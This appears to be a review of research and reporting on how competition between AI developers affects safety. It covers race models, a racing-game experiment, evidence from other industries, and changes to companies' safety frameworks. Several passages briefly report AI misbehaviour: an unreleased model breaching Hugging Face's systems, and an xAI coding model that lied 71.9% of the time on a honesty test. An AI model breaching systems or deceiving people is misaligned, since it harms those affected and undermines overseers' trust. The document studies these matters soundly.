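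The contest looks less important if the danger is smaller. When racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%, removing only the contest lowers it to about 10%, and removing only the externality lowers it to about 8%. The contest's average share of the reduction from 25% to 3.8% falls to 44%, and the externality accounts for the rest. The value of a month at racing speed is also much lower, at 1.7%.

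These shares depend on an assumption about how fast labs race. Gan assumes labs put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to whatever makes this their best choice. Anything else that makes real labs hurry, such as a founder's ambition or government pressure, would therefore count in the model as competition for the prize. So would a belief that the technology is safer than the model assumes. If racing at full speed carried less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, labs would choose to go at least that fast without any contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10%, though the surveys did not ask specifically about a full-speed race. A chief executive who shares that view could race for reasons that have little to do with a rival.

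The common rule also nearly halts capability research, which gets only 0.06% of computing power. The period still ends after 69 months because the labs by then have about 2,900 times as much computing power as at the start, and 0.06% of that is more than three times what a racing lab uses for research in its first month. Investors might not pay for so many chips if models were hardly improving. A rule that could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months looks more achievable, but it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

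Labs in this model also don't cut safety's share of their computing power, which is always 5%. Racing leaves less time for safety research. In 18 months the labs accumulate about 1.5 units of safety knowledge, compared with 5.9 in 69 months. The model therefore supports the claim that racing adds danger, but it does not show that a rival makes a lab spend a smaller share on safety, an effect that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find in their model.

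### One careful lab, open findings and the Accord

If one lab cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring. Most of this fall comes from the first lab's own cut, because by the model's formula the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals had not reacted.

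Gan finds that rivals' reactions to a small act of restraint depend on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's business and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main scenario is exactly at that boundary. UChicago Harris describes a more encouraging result from the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals respond to a credible commitment by slowing down, and all the firms may end up better off. One developer's restraint can help in both models, but the reasons to expect rivals to follow are different.

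If every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the common rule's pace without being told to, because none could get ahead. One lab's research would bring the end of the period closer for all three labs and add to the danger for all three in the same proportion, so each lab would weigh danger against speed as the industry as a whole would.

This arrangement would be hard to sustain, because a lab could regain a head start by holding back a finding for a few months, and foreign rivals could use whatever the others published. Gan acknowledges both problems. The model also assumes that catastrophe comes from misaligned systems, so it leaves out the harm of letting criminals or hostile states learn how to build stronger models. For anyone who takes the outsider claim seriously, that may be the greatest harm from publishing.

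Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits from September 2026. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so each lab would still gain as much from hurrying. If audits persuaded every lab to raise safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25%, racing labs would put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54%. Adding a common rule on research would lower it to 4.1%.

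Better safety research has a similar side effect. If research yielded 25% more knowledge a month, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed. But each month of delay would be worth less to labs, so they would speed up, and the risk would fall only to 66%. On these figures, the Accord could still lower the risk substantially, even without slowing anyone down. The actual reduction would depend on whether the audits work, which the model doesn't address.

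### Releasing too early, or too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when two firms release a product that may turn out to be unsafe. A firm can release it in the first period and let the market reveal whether it is safe, or test it privately and release it in the second. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

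Suppose each firm's product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and the two products are either both safe or both unsafe. A safe product earns 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs 5 in liability before it is withdrawn. Firms share profits and losses equally if they release together. Private tests are perfect, so waiting reveals everything that an early release would. This example uses invented numbers but follows the paper's rules.

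Each firm expects 0.40 if both wait and 0.30 if both release early. When the early firm keeps 70% of the market, a firm that releases early alone expects 0.36, so neither wants to go first. But a firm whose rival releases early expects 0.30 by doing the same and only 0.24 by waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. If the early firm keeps 80% of the market, a firm that releases early alone expects 0.44, so both release early whatever each expects the other to do.

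Competition can also make firms wait too long. If private tests are poor and the products share the same risks, each firm would like its rival to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Suppose the tests are useless, the chance of being unsafe is 35%, the liability is 3 and the early firm keeps 60% of the market. A firm that releases first on its own then expects to lose 0.01, so neither firm goes first, even though releasing together would bring a combined profit of 0.25.

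As the chance of an unsafe product rises, the industry can go from releasing too early to releasing too late. At still higher levels of risk, no firm should release early. Premature release is more likely when firms' products are more similar, because a firm that releases early gains most from its lead when its rival's product is also safe. This matters for AI because many systems rely on a few underlying models and may share their flaws.

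Courts could correct part of the problem by setting liability at the right level, but firms would still have a reason to release early to take customers from each other. Choi and colleagues see this as a reason to regulate risk directly. Their argument about waiting too long to release applies best to harms that a company can stop by withdrawing its product. It gives little reason to release a system whose first failure could be irreversible.

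### Capabilities that rivals can't see

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. When the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

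In the simplest version, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra growth from racing is worth more than the safety of pacing, so steady pacing can't last. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because the leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between these two values, both racing and pacing are equilibria. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

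Below the lower boundary, the two firms earn more if both race than if both pace, so they have no commercial reason to want a common rule, although the public might want one. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to others.

If each firm sees only what its rival has released, a firm could race secretly for the whole delay between developing an AI model and deploying it, and keep its lead after its rival found out. With the values above and a discount rate of 3, the formula implies that pacing can hold despite a delay of up to 0.09 of the model's time units at a hazard of 0.6, and up to 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. These units don't correspond to months, but the comparison shows how much more secrecy is possible without ending an agreement when the firms have more to lose. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing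 can hold despite any delay.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and report on its unreleased models. In the 2013 model, knowledge of rivals' capabilities often increased the danger, but no team could respond to a rival's move. When firms can respond, each knows that if it is seen cheating, its rival will start racing. This threat can deter both from cheating, so revealing capabilities is more useful once an agreement exists than in a race without one. Transparency won't start an agreement by itself, since racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay.

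### What the papers leave unmeasured

All four papers describe conditions in which firms go faster than is best for them as a group, so a common rule could benefit the firms themselves. The models don't establish that these conditions hold in the AI industry today, which depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much a lead is worth.

The value of a lead might be the easier of the two to measure. Researchers could study how many customers stay with a developer after a rival releases a better model, or how much revenue a few months' delay costs. Gan instead works backwards from an assumed racing speed. Executives' beliefs about the danger also matter, but their public warnings are weak evidence of the probabilities they use when setting a release date.

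None of the papers measures whether a real developer reduced its testing or safety staff because of a competitor. They also model only catastrophes that the competing firms cause, so they don't estimate what someone outside the race could do with an AI model those firms built.

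## Measured effects of competition on safety: an experiment and three other fields

Researchers who model races assume that people facing a rival respond to the payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han tested this by having people play a racing game for real money. Their game follows the theory closely but is very different from work at an AI company. Fields with long records, such as protein research, vehicle inspection and nuclear power, provide better evidence of how competition affects actual work.

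### A race for two pounds

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each played a company in a technological race against one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. A Safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. From round 5 onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. If the two were level, they split the prize.

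Players also earned a small number of points in each round. Two Safe players got 1 point each, and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe carried the risk of a setback, in which a winner lost everything earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, and a player's own risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. In the 60% version, for example, someone who chose Unsafe a third of the time had a 20% risk. A player who lost the race faced no setback and kept the points from each round.

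In a race of exactly nine rounds, these rules give a player the following expected points.

| Player's choices, and the rival's | 10% version | 60% version | 90% version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, rival always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe, rival always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

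In the 10% version, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe. In the other versions they do much worse, and always choosing Unsafe isn't worthwhile even against a careful rival. But a single Unsafe round is enough to break a tie and win the whole prize, and in the 90% version it carries only a 10% risk of a setback. A high maximum risk therefore discourages choosing Unsafe every round much more than it discourages choosing it once.

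### Two failed predictions and some patterns found afterwards

Domingos and Han preregistered their predictions in May 2024, before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often in the 90% version than in the 60% version. They also expected people's choices to depend on their general attitude to risk, judged by which of six gambles each person picked before the race.

Neither prediction held. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs and the 2,888 decisions they made from the second round onwards. They chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% version and 56.4% in the 90% version. The gambles they had picked did not predict their choices in either version.

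The researchers added the 10% version later, after people did not behave as the original model predicted. Participants in this version chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from the other versions is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in a regression that accounts for participants' backgrounds and the influence of paired participants on each other. The versions also drew different mixes of people, with South Africans making up 69% of participants in the 10% version, 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. This result is therefore weak evidence that a lower personal risk made people more reckless.

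People responded strikingly little to a risk that changed the payoffs so much. Domingos and Han's own model predicts almost constant Unsafe play in the 60% version and almost none in the 90% version if simulated players readily copy whatever earns more. The model comes closer to the real results when simulated players often switch strategy at random and hardly respond to earnings, but then the payoffs explain little of their behavior. Participants may have found the payoffs hard to calculate, or not cared enough about a £2 prize.

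After the predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. These findings are exploratory, so they are more likely than predicted results to be accidents of one sample. The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rival's previous choice. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

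The size of this effect depends on the method. In the fullest version of that regression, a player who has just chosen Safe in a close race has 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival has just played Unsafe. The preregistered type of analysis, which allows each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play, gives a ratio of only 1.3, and the result narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

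The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in one regression (*p* = 0.048). A second regression, the same except that it omits each player's first-round choice, gives an increase of about a quarter that is not significant (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the relationship was reversed, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

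The effect of falling behind is hard to measure, partly because Unsafe moves put people in the lead. Players who prefer the Unsafe option will often be ahead for that reason, which could hide a real effect of being behind. Giving one player in each pair a head start at random would separate that effect from the players' own preferences.

The experiment also cannot show how much competition itself matters, because the researchers did not vary it. Domingos and Han acknowledge among their study's limitations that every participant had one rival and the same prize for winning. Choosing Unsafe also earned a participant 1.4 more points per round whatever the rival did, so some people might have chosen it without a rival. Measuring the effect of racing would require a comparison group that developed the technology alone, or whose prize did not depend on finishing first.

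Earlier experiments did vary the contest, and in those that Domingos and Han review, people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when more of the reward went to the winner. Few of those studies involved a repeated race in which risky moves bring both faster progress and growing danger. The new experiment includes such a race, but a setback hurts only the player who suffers it. In an AI race, much of the concern is about accidents that hurt everyone, and people might be either more or less careful when others share the loss.

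### Language models in the same game

Domingos and Han also worked with Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues on *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which gave the game to language models. Before interpreting the choices, the team tested whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. A model's choices can therefore look strategic even when it can't reliably work out who is ahead.

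Those scores are for one small model, and the more capable models that played the game may understand it better. They still behaved very differently from each other. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. A researcher who used language models in place of human participants could get very different results by picking a different model. Pham and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested.

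### Biologists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on technical quality. One score is resolution, which is similar to the sharpness of a photograph. The archive also records when each team collected its data and submitted its result. Hill and Stein (2025) used these records in *Race to the Bottom* to compare how fast and how well scientists worked on 20,434 structures.

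The researchers couldn't observe how worried each team was about a rival, so they predicted how often other scientists would cite each project's result, using facts known before the project began, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it. They call this prediction the project's potential. As expected, important proteins attracted more teams. A project at the 10th percentile of potential had about a 6% chance of ending up in a race, and one at the 90th percentile had a chance about 4 percentage points higher.

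Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner, measured from data collection, and the quality of their results was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores followed a bell curve, a structure 0.7 standard deviations below average would rank around the 24th percentile.

Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the estimated effect by only about 10%, so the effect doesn't seem to arise mainly because important proteins are harder to work on. Nor does it seem to arise because careless scientists choose important topics, since the same lead scientist's high-potential projects tended to be lower in quality than their other projects.

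The best check comes from structural genomics groups, which receive public money to map as many kinds of protein as possible and have much less reason to race. They published papers on only 19% of their structures in the sample, compared with 83% for other labs. If high-potential proteins were simply harder to map, quality should fall with potential equally steeply in both groups. It fell more steeply in the other labs, and the difference implies that competition lowered the quality of high-potential work by about 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider this estimate conservative, since the publicly funded groups may also compete a little.

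Hill and Stein also compared structures that two teams had worked on at the same time with other structures and found almost no difference in quality, which fits less neatly with their other results. They argue that scientists respond to the fear of a rival, and that actual races are a poor measure of this fear. A team may hurry because it imagines a rival, or take its time because it doesn't know about a real one. This is plausible in a secretive field, but it means the main estimate relies on the comparison between the two kinds of lab.

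Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that, unlike Domingos and Han's, varied the level of competition. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that the chance of another team working on it was either below 10% or above 90%. Those told a rival was likely said they would finish in 11 months on average, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer quality checks, scoring 3.4% lower on that measure. The drop was between 5% and 10% for the more demanding checks, such as repeating the main experiment.

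In a wider survey with 8,237 responses, scientists in every field covered said they would work faster if they expected a rival, and in most fields they said they would also do fewer checks. They were answering about imaginary projects, so the survey may understate how much less careful people become in practice. The scientists planned to save about a third of their time while dropping very few of the checks on the list. The rest of the saving might come from working longer hours or doing each check less thoroughly.

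About 35% of the ordinary labs' structures missed a resolution threshold that researchers have proposed for drug design. Later teams recovered roughly three quarters of the quality lost to racing, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein put the cost of these improvements at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive began in 1971.

### Car inspections

Scientists in a race want good results but have too little time. A business may also lower its standards because its customers want it to. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found this in an analysis of 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State.

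Garages with more competitors nearby passed vehicles at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed, which suggests that they passed more vehicles to keep customers. A driver whose vehicle fails has to pay for repairs and can take the next inspection elsewhere. The state restricts what garages can charge for the test, so they can't attract customers by cutting the price, but they can by being lenient.

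This is a correlation, and places with many garages may differ from others in ways that also affect the results. But garages that failed a car were more likely to lose its owner as a customer, which is direct evidence of pressure to pass cars. This pressure arose without a race to be first. The garage and the driver both gained from an improper pass, while the people who breathed the exhaust had no part in the transaction.

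### Nuclear plants after market reform

Competition did not have this effect on American nuclear power. Many states reformed their electricity markets around the turn of the century, and utilities whose prices the state controlled sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept the profits from lower costs. Some policymakers feared they would spend less on safety.

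Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same period at those that utilities kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected the whole industry, such as new technology or stricter rules. The safety measures included fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Hausman found no evidence that safety got worse after a sale, and it improved on some measures.

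One likely reason is that an owner who sells at market prices loses revenue on every day of an unplanned shutdown, so the maintenance that prevents small faults can pay for itself. Owners also work under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that licenses reactors, keeps inspectors at the plants and can order a plant to shut down. Hausman's finding is about profit-seeking companies under close supervision, and it doesn't show that they would have been as careful without that supervision.

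The study also reveals little about the worst accidents. Meltdowns are too rare for a comparison of this kind to detect a change in their frequency, and the fires and radiation doses that inspectors record are only a rough guide to that frequency. An owner might prevent the small faults that interrupt sales while neglecting a backup system that it will probably never need. American law limits how much an owner must pay after a nuclear accident, so owners have less reason to spend money on preventing the largest ones.

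### Which of these conditions AI shares

Hill and Stein give three conditions a field must meet for racing to lower quality as it did in structural biology. Researchers must agree on which projects are most valuable, so that they crowd into the same ones. They must lose a lot by finishing second. Extra time must also steadily improve the work, since rushing may do little harm to a project that depends on a sudden breakthrough.

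Frontier AI developers meet the first condition fairly well, because they build similar general-purpose models for many of the same customers. How much a developer loses by coming second is less certain, as the dispute over the size of the prize in the formal models shows. The last condition holds for only some safety work. More weeks of testing will usually uncover more faults, but if controlling a highly capable system requires an idea nobody has had yet, losing a few months of ordinary testing may do little harm.

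None of the nuclear owners was racing to sell the first unit of electricity, so Hausman's result provides little evidence about the pressure to finish before a rival. It is more relevant to everyday competition among AI companies that already have products to sell, where the effect of competition probably depends on whether customers want the kind of safety in question.

A business that uses a model to answer customers' questions will notice if the model invents refunds or stops working, and can switch to a more reliable supplier. Competition should therefore encourage developers to fix such faults, just as an electricity market penalises a reactor that keeps shutting down. The same business gains almost nothing from a test of whether the model could help a stranger plan an attack. It may even prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, as drivers prefer a garage that passes more cars. Publishing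 test results wouldn't remove this pressure, because the drivers in New York could already tell which garages were lenient.

Competition could thus improve one kind of safety at a company while weakening another. A developer might make fewer embarrassing errors but spend less on preventing rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people. Its figures on ordinary reliability would then be a misleading guide to the risk of disaster, just as a reactor's record of small faults is a poor guide to the chance of a meltdown.

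Outside inspection is the clearest difference between AI and nuclear power. No US federal agency licenses frontier models the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and the audits in the White House Accord are voluntary. The garages were themselves inspectors, so their example is a warning about how to design such audits. If AI developers can choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor that delays a release risks losing the client to a more lenient competitor. If a public body assigned the auditors and paid them from a common fund, they would have much less incentive to be lenient.

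The harm from rushed work also depends on whether anyone can repair it later. Biologists could replace a poor protein structure, though at considerable expense. A developer can likewise correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, if someone notices the problem before it does serious harm. But the developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Together, these conditions suggest that competition is most likely to weaken checks for rare, severe harms to outsiders, especially when the checks would delay a release and no independent party requires them. The habits of protein labs can indicate where to look, but determining whether AI developers have cut such checks because of a rival requires evidence from the developers' own records.

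## AI developers' safety promises under competition

Frontier developers began to publish safety frameworks in 2023. In a framework, a company names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and lists the precautions it will take if a model acquires them. The frameworks are useful evidence about racing because a company usually makes a promise before it knows what it will have to give up to keep it, and readers can later compare versions to see which promises it withdrew.

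### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of capability with sets of precautions, called AI Safety Levels. The company promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a capability level before the matching precautions were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces the policy's main elements through to version 2.2, of May 2025, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

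Anthropic did relax smaller requirements along the way. In October 2024 it began to run its full tests every six months instead of every three. It said in its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against theft by sophisticated employees. It argued that misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's refusals, than from stolen weights. It did not mention competitors in explaining either change.

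Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended the company's general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, and the company declines to follow the recommendations alone. For AI that could do the work of a large team of top researchers, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that not even a leading state could misuse or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all its critical development work and publish risk reports that outsiders review.

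A narrower promise to delay survives in an appendix, and it depends on competitors.

| If Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate and... | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until the safeguards are adequate or the lead is gone |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A close rival has weak or unknown safeguards | Pause | No promise to delay |

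The appendix applies only to models that Anthropic classes as highly capable, and only when Anthropic has clear evidence of its lead or strong evidence about every close competitor. Without that evidence it has promised nothing, so the last row, which matters most for the racing claim, is likely to apply often. In the stag hunt described earlier, Anthropic would be a firm that tests fully only when it is confident its rival will too. A separate clause could raise standards. If a rival adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

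Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may also pause in other circumstances. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which still leaves the choice to the company. Version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. The Trust can now ask for an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval of the reviewers.

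The other two revisions changed definitions, which can matter as much as promises. In February, the higher of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons covered a model that could significantly help a team such as one with expert backing and moderate resources. Since May, to meet it, a model must be able to replace expertise that the team could otherwise get only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that helped such a team a great deal without replacing a specialist could meet the old threshold but not the new one. The new threshold is broader in one respect, because it counts weapons that could do about as much harm as COVID-19, while the old one required far more harm.

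In July Anthropic rewrote its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Its models now cross the threshold if they could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Automation that only offset a slowdown from other causes would not meet the second condition. The threshold also defines a highly capable model, so it determines when the remaining promises to delay apply.

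### Whether a lone pause helps

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

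A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department around the same time gives this argument some support. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of them. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that, hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but the department could still get models from a frontier developer.

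The argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, which any developer can believe about itself. And a lone pause may do some good. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint lowers the danger even if the others don't respond, although the model assumes all labs are equally careful.

Critics first disputed whether the old promise had ever been conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise it, and that the text had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy that way in conversation, and that it read as unconditional. Both accounts can be accurate, because a company can reserve the right to change a policy and still lead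 people to rely on it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make one if Anthropic can't. Anthropic wants developers to restrain themselves together, but that requires them to believe one another's promises, and they have less reason to do so after the most safety-conscious company has withdrawn one.

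Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the companies had created the race conditions themselves by stalling regulation for years. Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed. It endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner framework to comply with it. Anthropic kept the detailed promises in its voluntary policy, which it could change more freely. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

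Gallagher, who works on a project that tracks violations of company safety policies, agrees with Anthropic that its old policy failed because it bound only Anthropic. She concludes that outsiders should write the standards, as an independent board writes accounting standards for American companies.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical and requires safeguards for each level. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

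The condition about overall risk may be easy to meet when it matters most, because a second dangerous model may add little risk once one is available elsewhere. The last condition keeps OpenAI's standard above the careless rival's but lets it fall to just above that level. Anthropic has a related rule that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as the chief executive, must approve the risk report when a decision rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' systems.

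OpenAI's clause takes effect only after a rival's release. Anthropic withdrew the general promise in version 3.0 of its policy before any such release, and it acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

A company can also relax a requirement by reinterpreting it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found the wording clear. The dispute over interpretation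 did not require OpenAI to publicly announce a lower standard, as invoking the clause about rivals would have.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that another model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both as signs of growing risk. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was tightening its safety practices by extending its monitoring, adding safeguards earlier in development and devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*,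 puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the framework's Critical threshold. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra met this threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards. If the rewritten framework keeps the clause about rivals, a careless competitor could give OpenAI grounds to relax those safeguards too.

### Testing time, documents and staff

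The best-known evidence of shorter safety testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days. According to the report, some testers had less than a week with a new model, compared with about six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Both may be true, but people still need time to discover dangers that nobody has written a test for.

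Safety documents have also fallen behind releases. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult puzzle benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires a new evaluation when performance rises materially. When Gallagher asked whether Google had published one, a spokesperson said the older model's evaluations applied. Google later said it had also run further tests and found the model safe. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

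In its August 2025 framework, Elon Musk's company xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the rule didn't apply to coding models. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model acts on its own, as coding models often do.

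The evidence on staffing is less clear. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Without knowing how many people do the work and what authority they have, it is hard to tell whether a reorganisation reduced safety investment.

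Some employees who left blamed the race. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly" and reports that he suggested pacing agreements between labs or a temporary ban on some advances. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), he says the two companies focus more on beating each other and global competitors than on safety. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

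Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and left earlier in the year, was less specific. The Decoder quotes him as saying that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", which could refer to competition, money or something else. Coxon names the cause, but he specialized in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his account is better evidence of the companies' priorities than of any particular test they dropped. People who resign in protest are also more critical than those who stay, though they may be freer to speak.

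### How outside experts graded the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies using evidence available up to 3 June. The institute collected public documents on 37 indicators in six areas and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in the areas that matched their expertise, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across areas.

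| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
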